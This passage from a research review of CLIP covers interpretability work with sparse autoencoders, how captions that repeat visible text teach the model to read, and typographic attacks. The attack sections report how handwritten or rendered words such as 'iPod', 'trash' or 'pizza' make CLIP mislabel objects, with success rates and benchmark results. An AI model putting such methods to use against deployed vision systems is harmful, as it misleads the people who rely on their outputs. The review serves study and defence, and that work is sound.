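A better test is whether such features appear without captions. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, compared CLIP with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone. They didn't study the models' own units, which often mix several concepts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given picture. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes the features f(x) and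 then tries to rebuild x from them:

f(x) = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂ f(x) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the features)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each picture with only a few.

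Among the 24,576 features for CLIP, Stevens and colleagues found one for Brazil. It responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon crashes. The nearest candidates in DINOv2 didn't match these concepts. The candidate for Brazil, for example, responded most strongly to lamps.

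This supports the caption account, but the evidence is a few features inspected by hand, and the two models also learned from different images. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *Interpreting CLIP*, using images labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as objects, textures and materials. For each direction in embedding space that a model's classifier used, they checked which concepts the direction could reliably pick out, then counted the distinct concepts across all directions.

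CLIP models encoded substantially more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet's category labels. So did two of the three kinds of CLIP model that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text. The third kind, whose text also included the photographs' tags, encoded barely more concepts than a label-trained network. Captions therefore seem to enrich what a vision encoder represents, though how much depends on what they contain.

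### From units to a label

A single unit doesn't name a picture. In a zero-shot classification the units act together, and Goh and colleagues approximate the score for a label as

score = xᵀ W t / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

Here x lists the units' activations for the picture, t is the embedding of the written label, and W is a fixed table of weights. The product W t contains one number per unit, so the label determines how much each unit counts. The approximation ignores where in the picture each activation occurred.

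To examine these weights in a simple case, the researchers trained an ImageNet classifier that could use only about three units per category. The correct category was among its five highest-scoring answers for 56.4% of the images. This is poor by current standards but well above the 0.5% expected from five random guesses among 1,000 categories. The weights also make sense, with units for birds counting towards bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and units for string instruments counting towards violin and banjo.

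With three units, the score for a category is a weighted sum:

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

The sum includes the activations a₁, a₂ and a₃ but not what caused them. If a written word raises a₁ as much as a picture of the object would, it adds the same amount to the score. A classifier that relies on shared features therefore can't distinguish which kind of cue activated them, which is the fourth premise of OpenAI's argument. The finance unit's response to dollar signs is an example.

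The premise is weaker for a classifier that uses every unit. Goh and colleagues found units in the same layer that respond to typography itself, such as one for words ending in "-ing". A classifier could offset some of the effect of writing by giving these units negative weights. CLIP's training doesn't specifically reward this, because a word in a picture often helps identify the caption.

Combinations of units also represent things that have no unit of their own. The weights for "I feel jealous" are mainly on units for success and grumpiness. "Bored" combines relaxed and grumpy, and "surprised" combines celebration and shock. The researchers edited these lists by hand to remove units that responded to pairs of letters. To test the lists, they took the unit with the largest weight for each emotion, raised its activation while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score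 for the emotion word went up.

### Subjects and their associations

The units respond to a subject and to things connected with it. A Barack Obama unit responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and a morning unit responds to breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore compare the units to topics in a language model, which group words that tend to appear together. These associations are useful for matching photographs to captions, since a photograph of breakfast may well have a caption about the morning. They also mean a unit can be active when its main subject is absent.

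Some of the associations are prejudiced. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism, an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America, and a unit that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Comparing whole lists of activations reveals similar links. Goh and colleagues rendered words as images and subtracted the average activation over 10,000 words, to remove whatever all pictures of text have in common. The cosine similarity between "terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror". The weights for emotions are prejudiced too, since "pressured" draws on a unit for Asian culture.

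An association like this can be missed by looking only at a unit's strongest responses. The researchers labelled more than 400 images for a unit that responds most to the word "Ghana". At high activations, the images mostly showed flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are far more common, the unit seemed to respond mostly to ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would conclude that the unit responds to countries.

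Spelling may create associations too. One unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. Goh and colleagues suggest that a superficial resemblance in one form, here writing, may link such subjects, but they don't rule out coincidence.

### What single units leave out

CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it can recognise, and the same can be true of places. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell when one of their own photographs came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco unit. So CLIP can recognise something without having a dedicated unit for it, and a famous example like Spider-Man may not be typical of how it recognises things.

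The presence of a unit doesn't prove that the model relies on it. Switching the unit off to test this often reveals little, because many units encode the same concept and others make up for the loss, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) explain in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*.

One study examined transformer versions of CLIP, in which units affect the output mostly through later attention heads, components that move information between parts of the image. When the researchers replaced the activations of all the units in one late layer with average values, the model still classified 52.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they removed only those units' contributions through the later attention heads, accuracy fell to 29.6%. The first intervention did less damage because later parts of the network could adjust to it.

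By this measure, each unit mattered for less than 2% of images. Most units also contributed to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. Gandelsman and colleagues used these overlaps to generate pictures containing objects that shared units with a wrong category, and many of the pictures fooled CLIP. This is causal evidence that shared units can make CLIP confuse one thing with another, even when no writing or drawings are involved.

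The part of an image where a feature is active may not be the part that caused the activation. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a "despair" feature that was most active on a patch of empty floor. They traced the activation back through the network and found that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had caused it. This mismatch affected about 14% of the features they inspected in the layer where it was most common.

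Stevens and colleagues suppressed features to test whether they caused changes in the model's output. Removing a feature for a bird's markings changed the predicted species, and removing one for sand changed how the model labelled that part of a scene. These tests show that sparse features can affect a model's decisions. But they didn't include the Brazil or crash features, so they don't establish that CLIP recognises Brazil or crashes using a feature shared by photographs and cartoons.

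### Shared features and the recognition of drawings

If multimodal neurons explain CLIP's accuracy on renditions, models that handle renditions well should differ internally from models that don't. Crabbé and colleagues looked for such differences in 39 models. The number of concepts a model encoded didn't separate the two groups, because some of the CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs encoded as many as the robust models did. Encoding many visual concepts is therefore not enough to make a model robust. Counting concepts doesn't show whether one direction picks out the same object in a photograph and a drawing, so that kind of sharing may still matter.

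The difference they did find was in outlier features, entries of the embedding that are far larger than the rest. They measured these with kurtosis. For an embedding with d entries hᵢ, whose mean is μ and standard deviation σ, it is

kurtosis = (1/d) Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴

The fourth power makes a few extreme entries dominate the total. Entries that follow a bell curve give a value of about 3. Many robust CLIP models scored far above that, and none of the non-robust models did.

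Outlier features don't look much like multimodal neurons. In two of OpenAI's models, the direction that most influenced the classifier corresponded best to the textures "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large and varied training data produces both the outliers and the robustness, in which case the outliers would indicate robustness without causing it.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested sharing more directly by training CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs and the drawn styles in DomainNet. They tested all the models on the same categories. A model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of the sketches. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Also adding sketches of the tested categories raised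 it to 44.3%.

The researchers then fitted sparse autoencoders to some of the models and compared the most important features for each category across styles. In the models trained on more styles, these features overlapped more, by about 4 percentage points for sketches and 7 for clip art. Models that were better at recognizing a new style also had more shared features, as expected from the second premise of OpenAI's argument.

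Quick doodles were the exception. One model correctly labelled 50.7% of doodles from categories whose doodles it had trained on, but only 1.7% of doodles from other categories. Kempf and colleagues first suspected that captions naming the style had caused the model to represent doodles separately from other images. They retrained it with captions that never mentioned style. The final embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on doodles from the other categories fell to 0.7%.

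In the earlier layers, the doodles still shared fewer important units with the other styles. The model seemed to have learned to process doodles partly separately before arriving at the same result. The original finding by Goh and colleagues came from the end of the encoder, where a unit can respond to photographs and drawings even if the network processes them differently in earlier layers. Such a unit may not help with drawings of anything new.

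More recent work builds the shared features in during training. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP model whose embeddings have 55,296 entries, fewer than 1% of them active at a time. The pictures that most activated its "dog" feature included realistic photographs, abstract logos and written text. The model scored 90.7% on ImageNet-R and 66.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, while an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison scored 90.6% and 67.1%.

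Qin and colleagues also saved copies of the model during training. Most features already responded to both pictures and captions after 1% of training, but their subjects could later change completely. One feature responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

They then attached a language model and altered the features before passing them to it. Suppressing the "dog" feature and boosting the "cat" feature changed the description of a picture to match, so these features affect the output. The researchers caution that findings from their model don't carry over directly to existing CLIP models. Earlier sparse autoencoders, fitted to CLIP after training, had mostly found features that were active only for pictures or only for captions. That result is consistent with Goh and colleagues' findings, because a feature that is inactive for captions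 can still respond to a photograph of a written name.

This evidence does not settle the third premise, that writing and pictures generally act through the same units. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) examined the question for colour. They showed CLIP images of colour names printed in the wrong colour, such as "red" in green letters, and sorted its units by what activated them. Some units responded to a colour wherever it appeared, some to any word, and some to one colour name whatever colour its letters were. Others were multimodal and responded to both a colour and its written name.

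Many units were selective for text, especially in the deepest layers, and fewer were multimodal colour units. When the researchers asked CLIP for the colour of the letters on a white background, it gave the colour that the word named 81% of the time and the correct one 17%. We can't tell from a count of units which kind produced those mistakes. But because many units respond only to words, CLIP could be reading largely through features that play no part in recognising colours.

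## How CLIP learns to read text in images

CLIP is trained only to match images with their captions, but reading helps with this task because many captions repeat words that are visible in the image. The caption of a book cover, for example, is often just the title and the author's name. Few of the other 32,767 captions in the batch are likely to contain that title, so an encoder that can read the cover can find the right caption without recognising anything else on it.

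Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, call an easy feature like this a shortcut. It lowers the training loss but may not be enough for the task people want the model to do. To study shortcuts, they added matching identifiers to pictures and their captions, with no meaning beyond linking the two. They trained a small model from scratch and trained a CLIP model further. Both models came to rely mainly on the identifiers and lost other information that the pictures and captions shared. A title on a book cover works much like one of these identifiers, though it also has meaning.

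If reading comes from captions, vision models trained without captions should read badly. Xiao, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MIEB*, tested this by turning sentences into images. They compared the similarity of two images' embeddings with people's ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning. A score of 100 means the model ranks the pairs exactly as people do, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. One of OpenAI's larger CLIP models, ViT-L/14, scored 64.5, and the best of the CLIP-style encoders scored 72.0. Two models trained on images alone, DINOv2 and MoCo-v3, scored 13.0 and 14.3. These two also learned from different images than the CLIP models did, perhaps with less writing in them, so captions may not account for the whole gap.

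### Repeated words in two billion captions

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat visible text. They ran a text-recognition program on all 1.99 billion images in LAION-2B, a larger relative of the LAION-400M collection. For each pair they then calculated

repetition rate = (distinct caption words found in the image) / (distinct caption words)

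The program found text in 54.6% of the images. Across the whole collection, 15.4% of caption words appeared in the image exactly as spelled, and 30.5% did under approximate matching, which allows for a few wrong letters. The true figure probably lies between the two, because exact matching misses words the program misread, and approximate matching can count different words with similar spellings.

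About a third of all the images contained at least one word from their caption. In a much smaller check by hand, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023, *T-MARS*) looked at 500 LAION pairs and found text related to the caption in about 40% of the images. In about half of those, or 20.7% of the sample, the text was the only thing in the image that matched the caption.

### Painting out the words

Lin and colleagues tested how much the visible words matter to CLIP by painting over them, filling each patch from its surroundings, and remeasuring the cosine similarity between image and caption. Almost any damage to an image might lower its score, so for comparison they also painted over patches shaped like the text in other images. The table gives the mean cosine similarities for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model.

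| Images | Mean cosine with caption |
|---|---|
| No text in the image | 0.322 |
| Text in the image, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text painted out | 0.297 |
| Random patches of the same kind painted out | 0.326 |
| Only words repeated in the caption painted out | 0.299 |

Painting out the text lowered the mean by 0.038, and painting out random patches lowered it by 0.010. The words therefore account for about 0.029, or three quarters of the drop. This is a large effect for CLIP because, with its scale factor of 100, a gain of 0.029 for one caption multiplies its odds over any other caption by about 17.

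Removing only the words that also appeared in the caption lowered CLIP's score almost as much as removing all the text, so the score depends mainly on how well the words in the image match those in the caption. Some image-caption pairs scored higher once distracting text, such as a watermark or a name printed on a bag, was removed.

### Training with and without repeated text

Lin and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on subsets of LAION-2B, chosen by how much text the images contained and how much of it the captions repeated. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet for two kinds of vision encoder trained on 12 million image-caption pairs.

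| Training pairs | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 36.0 | 31.4 |
| No text in any image | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| Text in every image | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Text in every image, none of it in the caption | 34.9 | 30.2 |
| At least 30% of caption words in the image | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| All caption words in the image | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Text in the images did little harm as long as the captions didn't repeat it. When the captions did repeat it, the models learned to read but hardly learned to recognise objects. Their poor object recognition may come partly from the choice of images, because selecting for repeated words favours book covers, posters and slogans over photographs of ordinary objects. The captions were also shorter in the subsets with the most repetition.

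Reading is useful for some tasks. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on subsets of three million image-text pairs. Compared with training on a random subset, training on images that all contained text raised BLIP's accuracy from 15.4% to 19.1% on questions that require reading, but lowered it from 71.1% to 68.9% on questions about ordinary photographs.

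### The filtering loop

LAION kept only image-caption pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.28, as measured with OpenAI's CLIP. Suppose a poster would score 0.25 on its picture alone, but its caption repeats its printed title, which adds 0.04. The poster passes the filter with 0.29, while a photograph without text that scores 0.27 does not, although its picture matches its caption better. Captions in the filtered data therefore repeat text from the image more often than captions on the web do, and a model trained on this data may learn to read even better. If someone uses that model to filter the next dataset, the filter will again favor such pairs.

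Lin and colleagues found signs of this loop. They rendered single words on plain backgrounds and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its word. OpenAI's CLIP averaged 0.317, while OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION-2B, averaged 0.368. They also examined Conceptual 12M, a web dataset filtered with rules instead of CLIP. In that dataset, 6.2% of caption words appeared exactly in the images, compared with 15.4% for LAION-2B. The rules may have removed repeated text for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CLIP.

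The loop strengthens reading, but a model can learn to read without it. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs scored 0.338 on the same word test, slightly above OpenAI's CLIP. Ordinary web captions evidently repeat enough of the text in their images for a model to learn to read.

Image-text pairs with higher CLIP scores can be worse training data. When Lin and colleagues selected pairs whose scores depended more and more on text visible in the images, the mean score rose from 0.319 to 0.376, but the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on three million such pairs fell from 18.1% to 0.9%.

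In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) report that filtering with OpenAI's CLIP is still popular, and warn that the selected data reflect the filter model's biases as well as its abilities. They propose training a model that repeatedly chooses its own data, which removes the dependence on OpenAI's model. But their method still ranks pairs by the cosine similarity between picture and caption embeddings, so it has no specific defence against captions that repeat text in the picture.

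### Filtering out text that replaces the picture

Deleting every image that contains text would also delete many useful pictures, such as a photo of a wine bottle with a readable label. Maini and colleagues developed T-MARS to keep those. A program first finds the text in each image, without reading it, and fills the area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. An existing CLIP model then scores how well the altered image matches its caption. T-MARS discards the lower-scoring half of the pairs and trains a new model on the rest, using the original images.

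The researchers tested this on 64 million LAION pairs. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models with less data went through each pair more often. The table shows percent accuracy for a ViT-B/32 encoder. The last column is the average accuracy on six shifted test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training data | Share of pairs kept | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
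|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 20.4 | 18.0 |
| Highest ordinary CLIP scores | 50% | 20.1 | 17.3 |
| No images whose text matches the caption | 86.4% | 23.1 | 19.0 |
| T-MARS | 50% | 25.8 | 21.1 |

Removing the half of the data with the lowest ordinary CLIP scores didn't help, probably because LAION had already used that score to remove the worst mismatches between images and captions. In *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, Go, Lee and Choi (2026) similarly find that once a filter has removed the obvious mismatches, a stricter one no longer favours captions that teach a model about objects, attributes and relations.

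Filtering by ordinary CLIP scores did help on DataComp, a benchmark for filtering methods that starts from less filtered web data. In its pool of 128 million image-text pairs, filtering by these scores raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%, and filtering with T-MARS raised it to 33.0%.

T-MARS keeps some pairs it should remove and removes some it should keep. Of the 500 pairs that the researchers had sorted by hand, it removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched the caption. It also removed 50 of the 96 in which both the text and the picture matched, and 76 of the 234 in which the picture matched and there was no text.

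To see which types of pairs harm the model, Maini and colleagues started from 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and added pairs of one type at a time. Photographs with their own caption printed on them helped about as much as photographs without text. Unrelated pictures with the caption printed on them did as much harm as pairs with the wrong caption, partly because the experiment's design paired the right words with the wrong object. The result for the helpful pairs is more informative, because it shows that visible text didn't stop the model from learning from the picture, at least when most of the other training pairs had no text to read.

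### The languages CLIP can read

OpenAI selected English captions for CLIP's training, but Goh and colleagues found that the model also recognises the meaning of some words in other languages. One unit responds to images of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to the Indonesian "Selamat". They found no word in a non-Latin script that CLIP connected with its meaning. CLIP does recognise many of the scripts themselves, so Arabic or Chinese writing activates units for the corresponding region.

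Newer measurements mostly agree. *On the Design Fundamentals of Pixel Text Representation Learning* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of sentence test as Xiao and colleagues in several languages. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 56.7 in English, 47.5 in French, 44.2 in Spanish and 37.5 in German, but only 14.1 in Russian and 12.1 in Chinese. It scored 23.4 in Polish, so a Latin alphabet alone doesn't ensure a high score.

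Arabic seems to be an exception. On a different set of sentences, the model scored 39.1 when both sentences in a pair were in Arabic. But sentences with similar meanings often share words, so a model can match the shapes in two images without understanding the text. Matching shapes is harder when the sentences are in different languages. The model scored 45.7 for English with German and 44.1 for English with French, but 19.0 for English with Arabic.

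These limits come from the training data, not from vision encoders in general. The encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model from China that accepts images, scored about 48 in Russian and 47 in Chinese. Yuan and colleagues trained it further on images of text in many languages, which raised both scores above 60. This model scored 50.1 when comparing Arabic sentences with each other but only 1.4 when comparing English sentences with Arabic ones, so learning to compare sentences in a new script doesn't automatically connect them to English sentences with the same meaning.

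### Reading and recognising drawings

CLIP could have learned to read and to recognise drawings from different parts of its data. Captions that repeat the text in an image teach it to read, while its ability to recognise drawings depends heavily on the renditions in the training set. If so, a model might have either ability without the other.

Lin and colleagues removed every LAION-2B image in which their program found text, filtered the rest for quality and trained a CLIP model on the remaining 107 million pairs. On the test with single rendered words, the model's cosine similarity was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP. The program had missed some text, and cosines from separately trained models aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the new model reads text much less than OpenAI's does.

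It reached 52.6% on ImageNet and averaged 40.4% on the shifted test sets. OpenAI's model, trained on nearly four times as many pairs, scored 63.3% and 48.5%. Both models were about 77% as accurate on the shifted sets as on ImageNet's ordinary photographs. Losing most of its ability to read text therefore doesn't seem to have hurt the model more on unusual images than on ordinary ones. But the average includes several sets of photographs, so it could hide a loss on drawings.

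Models may also learn to read without much help from natural images. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model only on rendered text, it did as well on the sentence tests as one also trained on natural images, but much worse at finding real documents with charts and complex layouts. The evidence is limited because both models started from an encoder that had already learned from ordinary images.

These experiments make it plausible that reading is a separate shortcut, and that engineers could weaken it by changing the training data. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) finds that training data affect how easily misleading text fools a model. But the same data also favour linking words with pictures. In 19.1% of the pairs that Maini and colleagues sorted, both the picture and the text in it matched the caption, as on a Superman book that showed the hero and his name. A model trained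 without text shows that recognising objects doesn't require reading, but OpenAI's CLIP learned both at once and may still use some of the same units for both.

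## Misleading labels and typographic attacks on CLIP

In OpenAI's demonstration, CLIP correctly classified a Granny Smith apple, but labelled it an iPod after the researchers stuck a piece of paper on it with "iPod" written by hand. Gizmodo reported that the model's confidence was higher for the wrong answer than it had been for the right one. OpenAI called this a typographic attack, in which someone writes a misleading word in a scene and the model labels the object according to the word.

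According to the credits in the article by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read, and he suggested typographic attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images.

### A word written eight times

To measure how often a label fools the model, Goh and colleagues automated the attack. Their program wrote a word at the same eight points on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and they counted how often the model's top answer changed to a target category. Photographs that the model had already put in that category didn't count as successes. Without added text, the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

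| Word written on the photograph | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The article's text gives 97% for the most successful attacks but lists 95.4% for "trash", a difference too small to matter here.

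In one example, the model gave "chihuahua" a probability of 17.5% for a photograph of a chihuahua, just ahead of another small breed. With "pizza" written across the photograph eight times, the probability of "chihuahua" fell to 1.5% and that of "pizza" was 83.7%.

The success rates are for words the researchers picked because they seemed likely to work. They found some by looking for units in the network that respond strongly to particular text, and others by trying short category names. A word chosen at random would probably succeed less often.

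Some of the words don't name the target category. Adding "meow" to the photographs made CLIP answer "Siamese cat" almost half the time. The researchers found the "trash" attack through a unit that responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". These findings fit the third premise of OpenAI's argument, that the features CLIP uses to recognise things also respond to writing. They don't prove it, because a word activates many units at once and a success rate doesn't show which of them changed the answer.

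### Pen and paper

Image classifiers had other known weaknesses before CLIP. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a wrong category, change every pixel slightly to raise that probability, and repeat until the classifier's answer changes. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. The calculation requires some programming and, in its basic form, access to the model's weights. Other researchers had used similar calculations to design adversarial patches, which are printed stickers that make a classifier report, for instance, a toaster. They had also used them to design a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle.

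A typographic attack requires no calculation or access to the model. The attacker only has to know that the model responds to text in images, and Goh and colleagues remark that even a six-year-old could carry out the attack. They describe their success rates as competitive with those of the original adversarial patch, although that work used a different model.

The attack doesn't work on a model that can't read text, and anyone looking at the picture can see the word. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) lists this visibility as a limitation of its own attacks on CLIP. But people often put written labels on things, so a visible word may not look suspicious.

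CLIP is also vulnerable to changes too small to see. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten category names onto the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100% when every picture had the correct name on it. Even with the correct label in place, Fort could change CLIP's answer by altering the pixels slightly, and then change it back by adding another copy of the label.

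Noever and Miller Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, describe CLIP as a model that tends to "read first, look later". They tried many kinds of contradictory label, usually testing each on a single picture, so their results show that such labels can mislead CLIP but not how often they do. A small "bike" label on a picture of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while larger labels reading "mountain bike" and "oxcart" did change it. The label "meat loaf" changed the answer for an empty crossword puzzle, but it had to be larger to do so when other words filled the background.

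The letters also had to be easy to read. When Noever and Miller Noever wrote "alphabet" in letters made of spider webs, CLIP classified the image as "spider web". Exact spelling mattered only in some cases. CLIP classified an apple labelled "beetle", a word that wasn't among the possible answers, as a "bee", and misspelled labels still led it to misclassify a golf ball. But changing "Granny" to "Grannie" made another label ineffective.

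### Handwritten notes in real scenes

SCAM (Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models) tests the attack on a larger scale and in real scenes. Westerhoff and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated English word or short phrase handwritten on a sticky note beside it. Nine people took the photographs indoors and outdoors with nine different smartphones. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words or phrases, such as "honey", "zebra" and "no left turn". The largest earlier collection of this kind had 1,000 images but only 100 objects and 100 words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, still describes SCAM as the largest real-world set.

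Each photograph comes in three versions. The first is the original. In the second, the researchers covered the writing with the note's colour, leaving the object and a blank note. In the third, they put the same word back in a standard computer font, matching the colour of the original ink. Because the rest of the scene is identical, any difference in a model's answers comes from the writing.

The model has to choose between two labels, the name of the object and the word on the note. The researchers inserted each label into a range of phrases, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a drawing of a clock", and averaged the embeddings for each label before the usual zero-shot classification. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score below that means the model chooses the written word more often than the object's name.

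Nearly all the encoders with a reasonable amount of training scored above 96% when the handwritten words were covered. Leaving the words visible lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across all 99 encoders. OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so it chose the word about twice as often as the object.

The average understates the problem for models that people would use, because it includes 13 encoders, out of 99, that were trained on 128 million examples or fewer. The notes had almost no effect on these 13. One of them scored 88.1% with the word covered and 89.8% with it visible. They could recognise many of the objects but apparently hadn't learned to read. Leaving them out raises the average loss to about 30 points.

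The computer font lowered average accuracy by 36 points, compared with 26 for handwriting. Westerhoff and colleagues still conclude that synthetic attacks are a reliable substitute for real ones, and their image-by-image comparison mostly supports this. Among encoders that scored over 90% with the words covered, handwriting fooled the average model on about 359 images. The same word in the computer font also fooled it on 341 of those, and on another 154 that the handwriting hadn't affected. Digitally added text can therefore show which images are vulnerable, but it tends to exaggerate how often a handwritten note would work.

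Average accuracy across all the models fell as the note took up more of the picture, which is consistent with the earlier examples from Noever and Miller Noever.

### What the training data contribute

CLIP learns to read from captions that repeat the text in their images, so its training data should affect how easily a label fools it. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same ViT-B/16 design trained on different datasets. A model trained on unfiltered pairs from CommonPool, the web collection behind the DataComp benchmark, had 88.7% accuracy on the handwritten attacks. A model trained on CommonPool pairs with high CLIP scores had 71.2%, and one trained on LAION-2B had 69.2%.

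The two CommonPool models can be compared directly because both were trained on about a billion examples, counting repeats. The LAION-2B model was trained on about 34 billion, so its lower score could come from the kind of data, the longer training or both.

Other models in the full results help to separate the two. The table shows accuracy on the handwritten attacks.

| Encoder | Training data | Examples seen | Accuracy (%) |
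|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 88.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered by CLIP score | 1 billion | 71.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool, unfiltered | 13 billion | 74.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool, filtered by CLIP score | 13 billion | 57.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION-2B | 12 billion | 69.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION-2B | 34 billion | 61.9 |

Filtering by CLIP score lowered scores by 17 to 18 points in both CommonPool comparisons, even though the second used a larger model and 13 times as many training examples. The filter was OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which itself scored only 40.1%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed on its own susceptibility, as would happen in the filtering loop that Lin and colleagues describe.

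Not all filters have this effect. When the filter selected pairs whose captions or images overlapped with ImageNet's categories, ViT-B/16 scored 91.8% and 91.0%, slightly better than without a filter. So the harm seems to come from filtering by CLIP score, not from having less data to choose from.

The two ViT-g/14 models show that the amount of training also matters. They have the same design and learned from the same collection, but the one that saw nearly three times as many examples scored seven points lower. Their batch sizes also differed, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it fits the results for the thirteen least-trained models, which recognised objects before they could read. With more training, a model gets better at both reading and recognising objects, and SCAM measures only the balance between the two.

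Neither explanation accounts for OpenAI's own models, which did badly at every size. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 39.7%, while the same design trained on LAION-400M, which has about as many image-text pairs, scored around 69%. OpenAI's choice of images and captions, or its training procedure, must have made its models more susceptible, but outside researchers can't tell which without the data.

### Larger models and smaller patches

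A larger encoder doesn't solve the problem. Across the 99 models, Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable relationship between parameter count and the accuracy lost to the notes.

They did find a relationship with patch size. A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches, and the number after the slash in a name such as ViT-B/16 is the patch width in pixels. Among six encoders trained on LAION-2B, the one with 32-pixel patches scored highest, at 74.7%, while those with 14- or 16-pixel patches scored between 61.9% and 70.9%. Smaller patches could help a model pick out thin strokes of handwriting, though the researchers didn't test this.

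The six encoders also differ in size, so comparing ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16 is more informative because the two are otherwise similar. The full results include both designs for six training sets.

| Training data | ViT-B/32 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 60.8 | 39.7 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0 | 58.7 |
| MetaCLIP, full collection | 79.9 | 60.8 |
| DataComp, largest version | 79.3 | 68.4 |
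| LAION-2B | 74.7 | 69.2 |
| LAION-400M | 63.5 | 68.9 |

The model with smaller patches was more vulnerable in five of the six cases, by between 5 and 21 points. LAION-400M is the exception.

Feeding a model larger pictures doesn't always make it more vulnerable, so finer vision can't be the whole explanation. The version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 that takes pictures 336 pixels wide scored six points lower than the standard one, but a SigLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches improved from 81.4% to 85.7% when Google trained it to take pictures 512 pixels wide. More detail helps a model recognize both the object and the word, so it could make the model either more or less vulnerable.

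SigLIP models were generally among the more robust. To compare designs on the same data, Westerhoff and colleagues used two SigLIP and two CLIP encoders from another project, which averaged 75.8% and 69.0% respectively. Almost all of that difference comes from the larger pair of models. The smaller pair differed by only one point, so this is weak evidence that SigLIP's yes-or-no training question protects a model from misleading labels.

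*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) still describes typographic attacks as a distinctive vulnerability of CLIP encoders and proposes a way to reduce it.

### Is it a mistake to read the label?

The apple did have the word "iPod" on it. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and a caption for that picture could well mention an iPod. If the only choices are "apple" and "iPod", neither describes an apple with a misleading label. On this view, the test allows only a partial description of the picture and then scores what is missing as an error.

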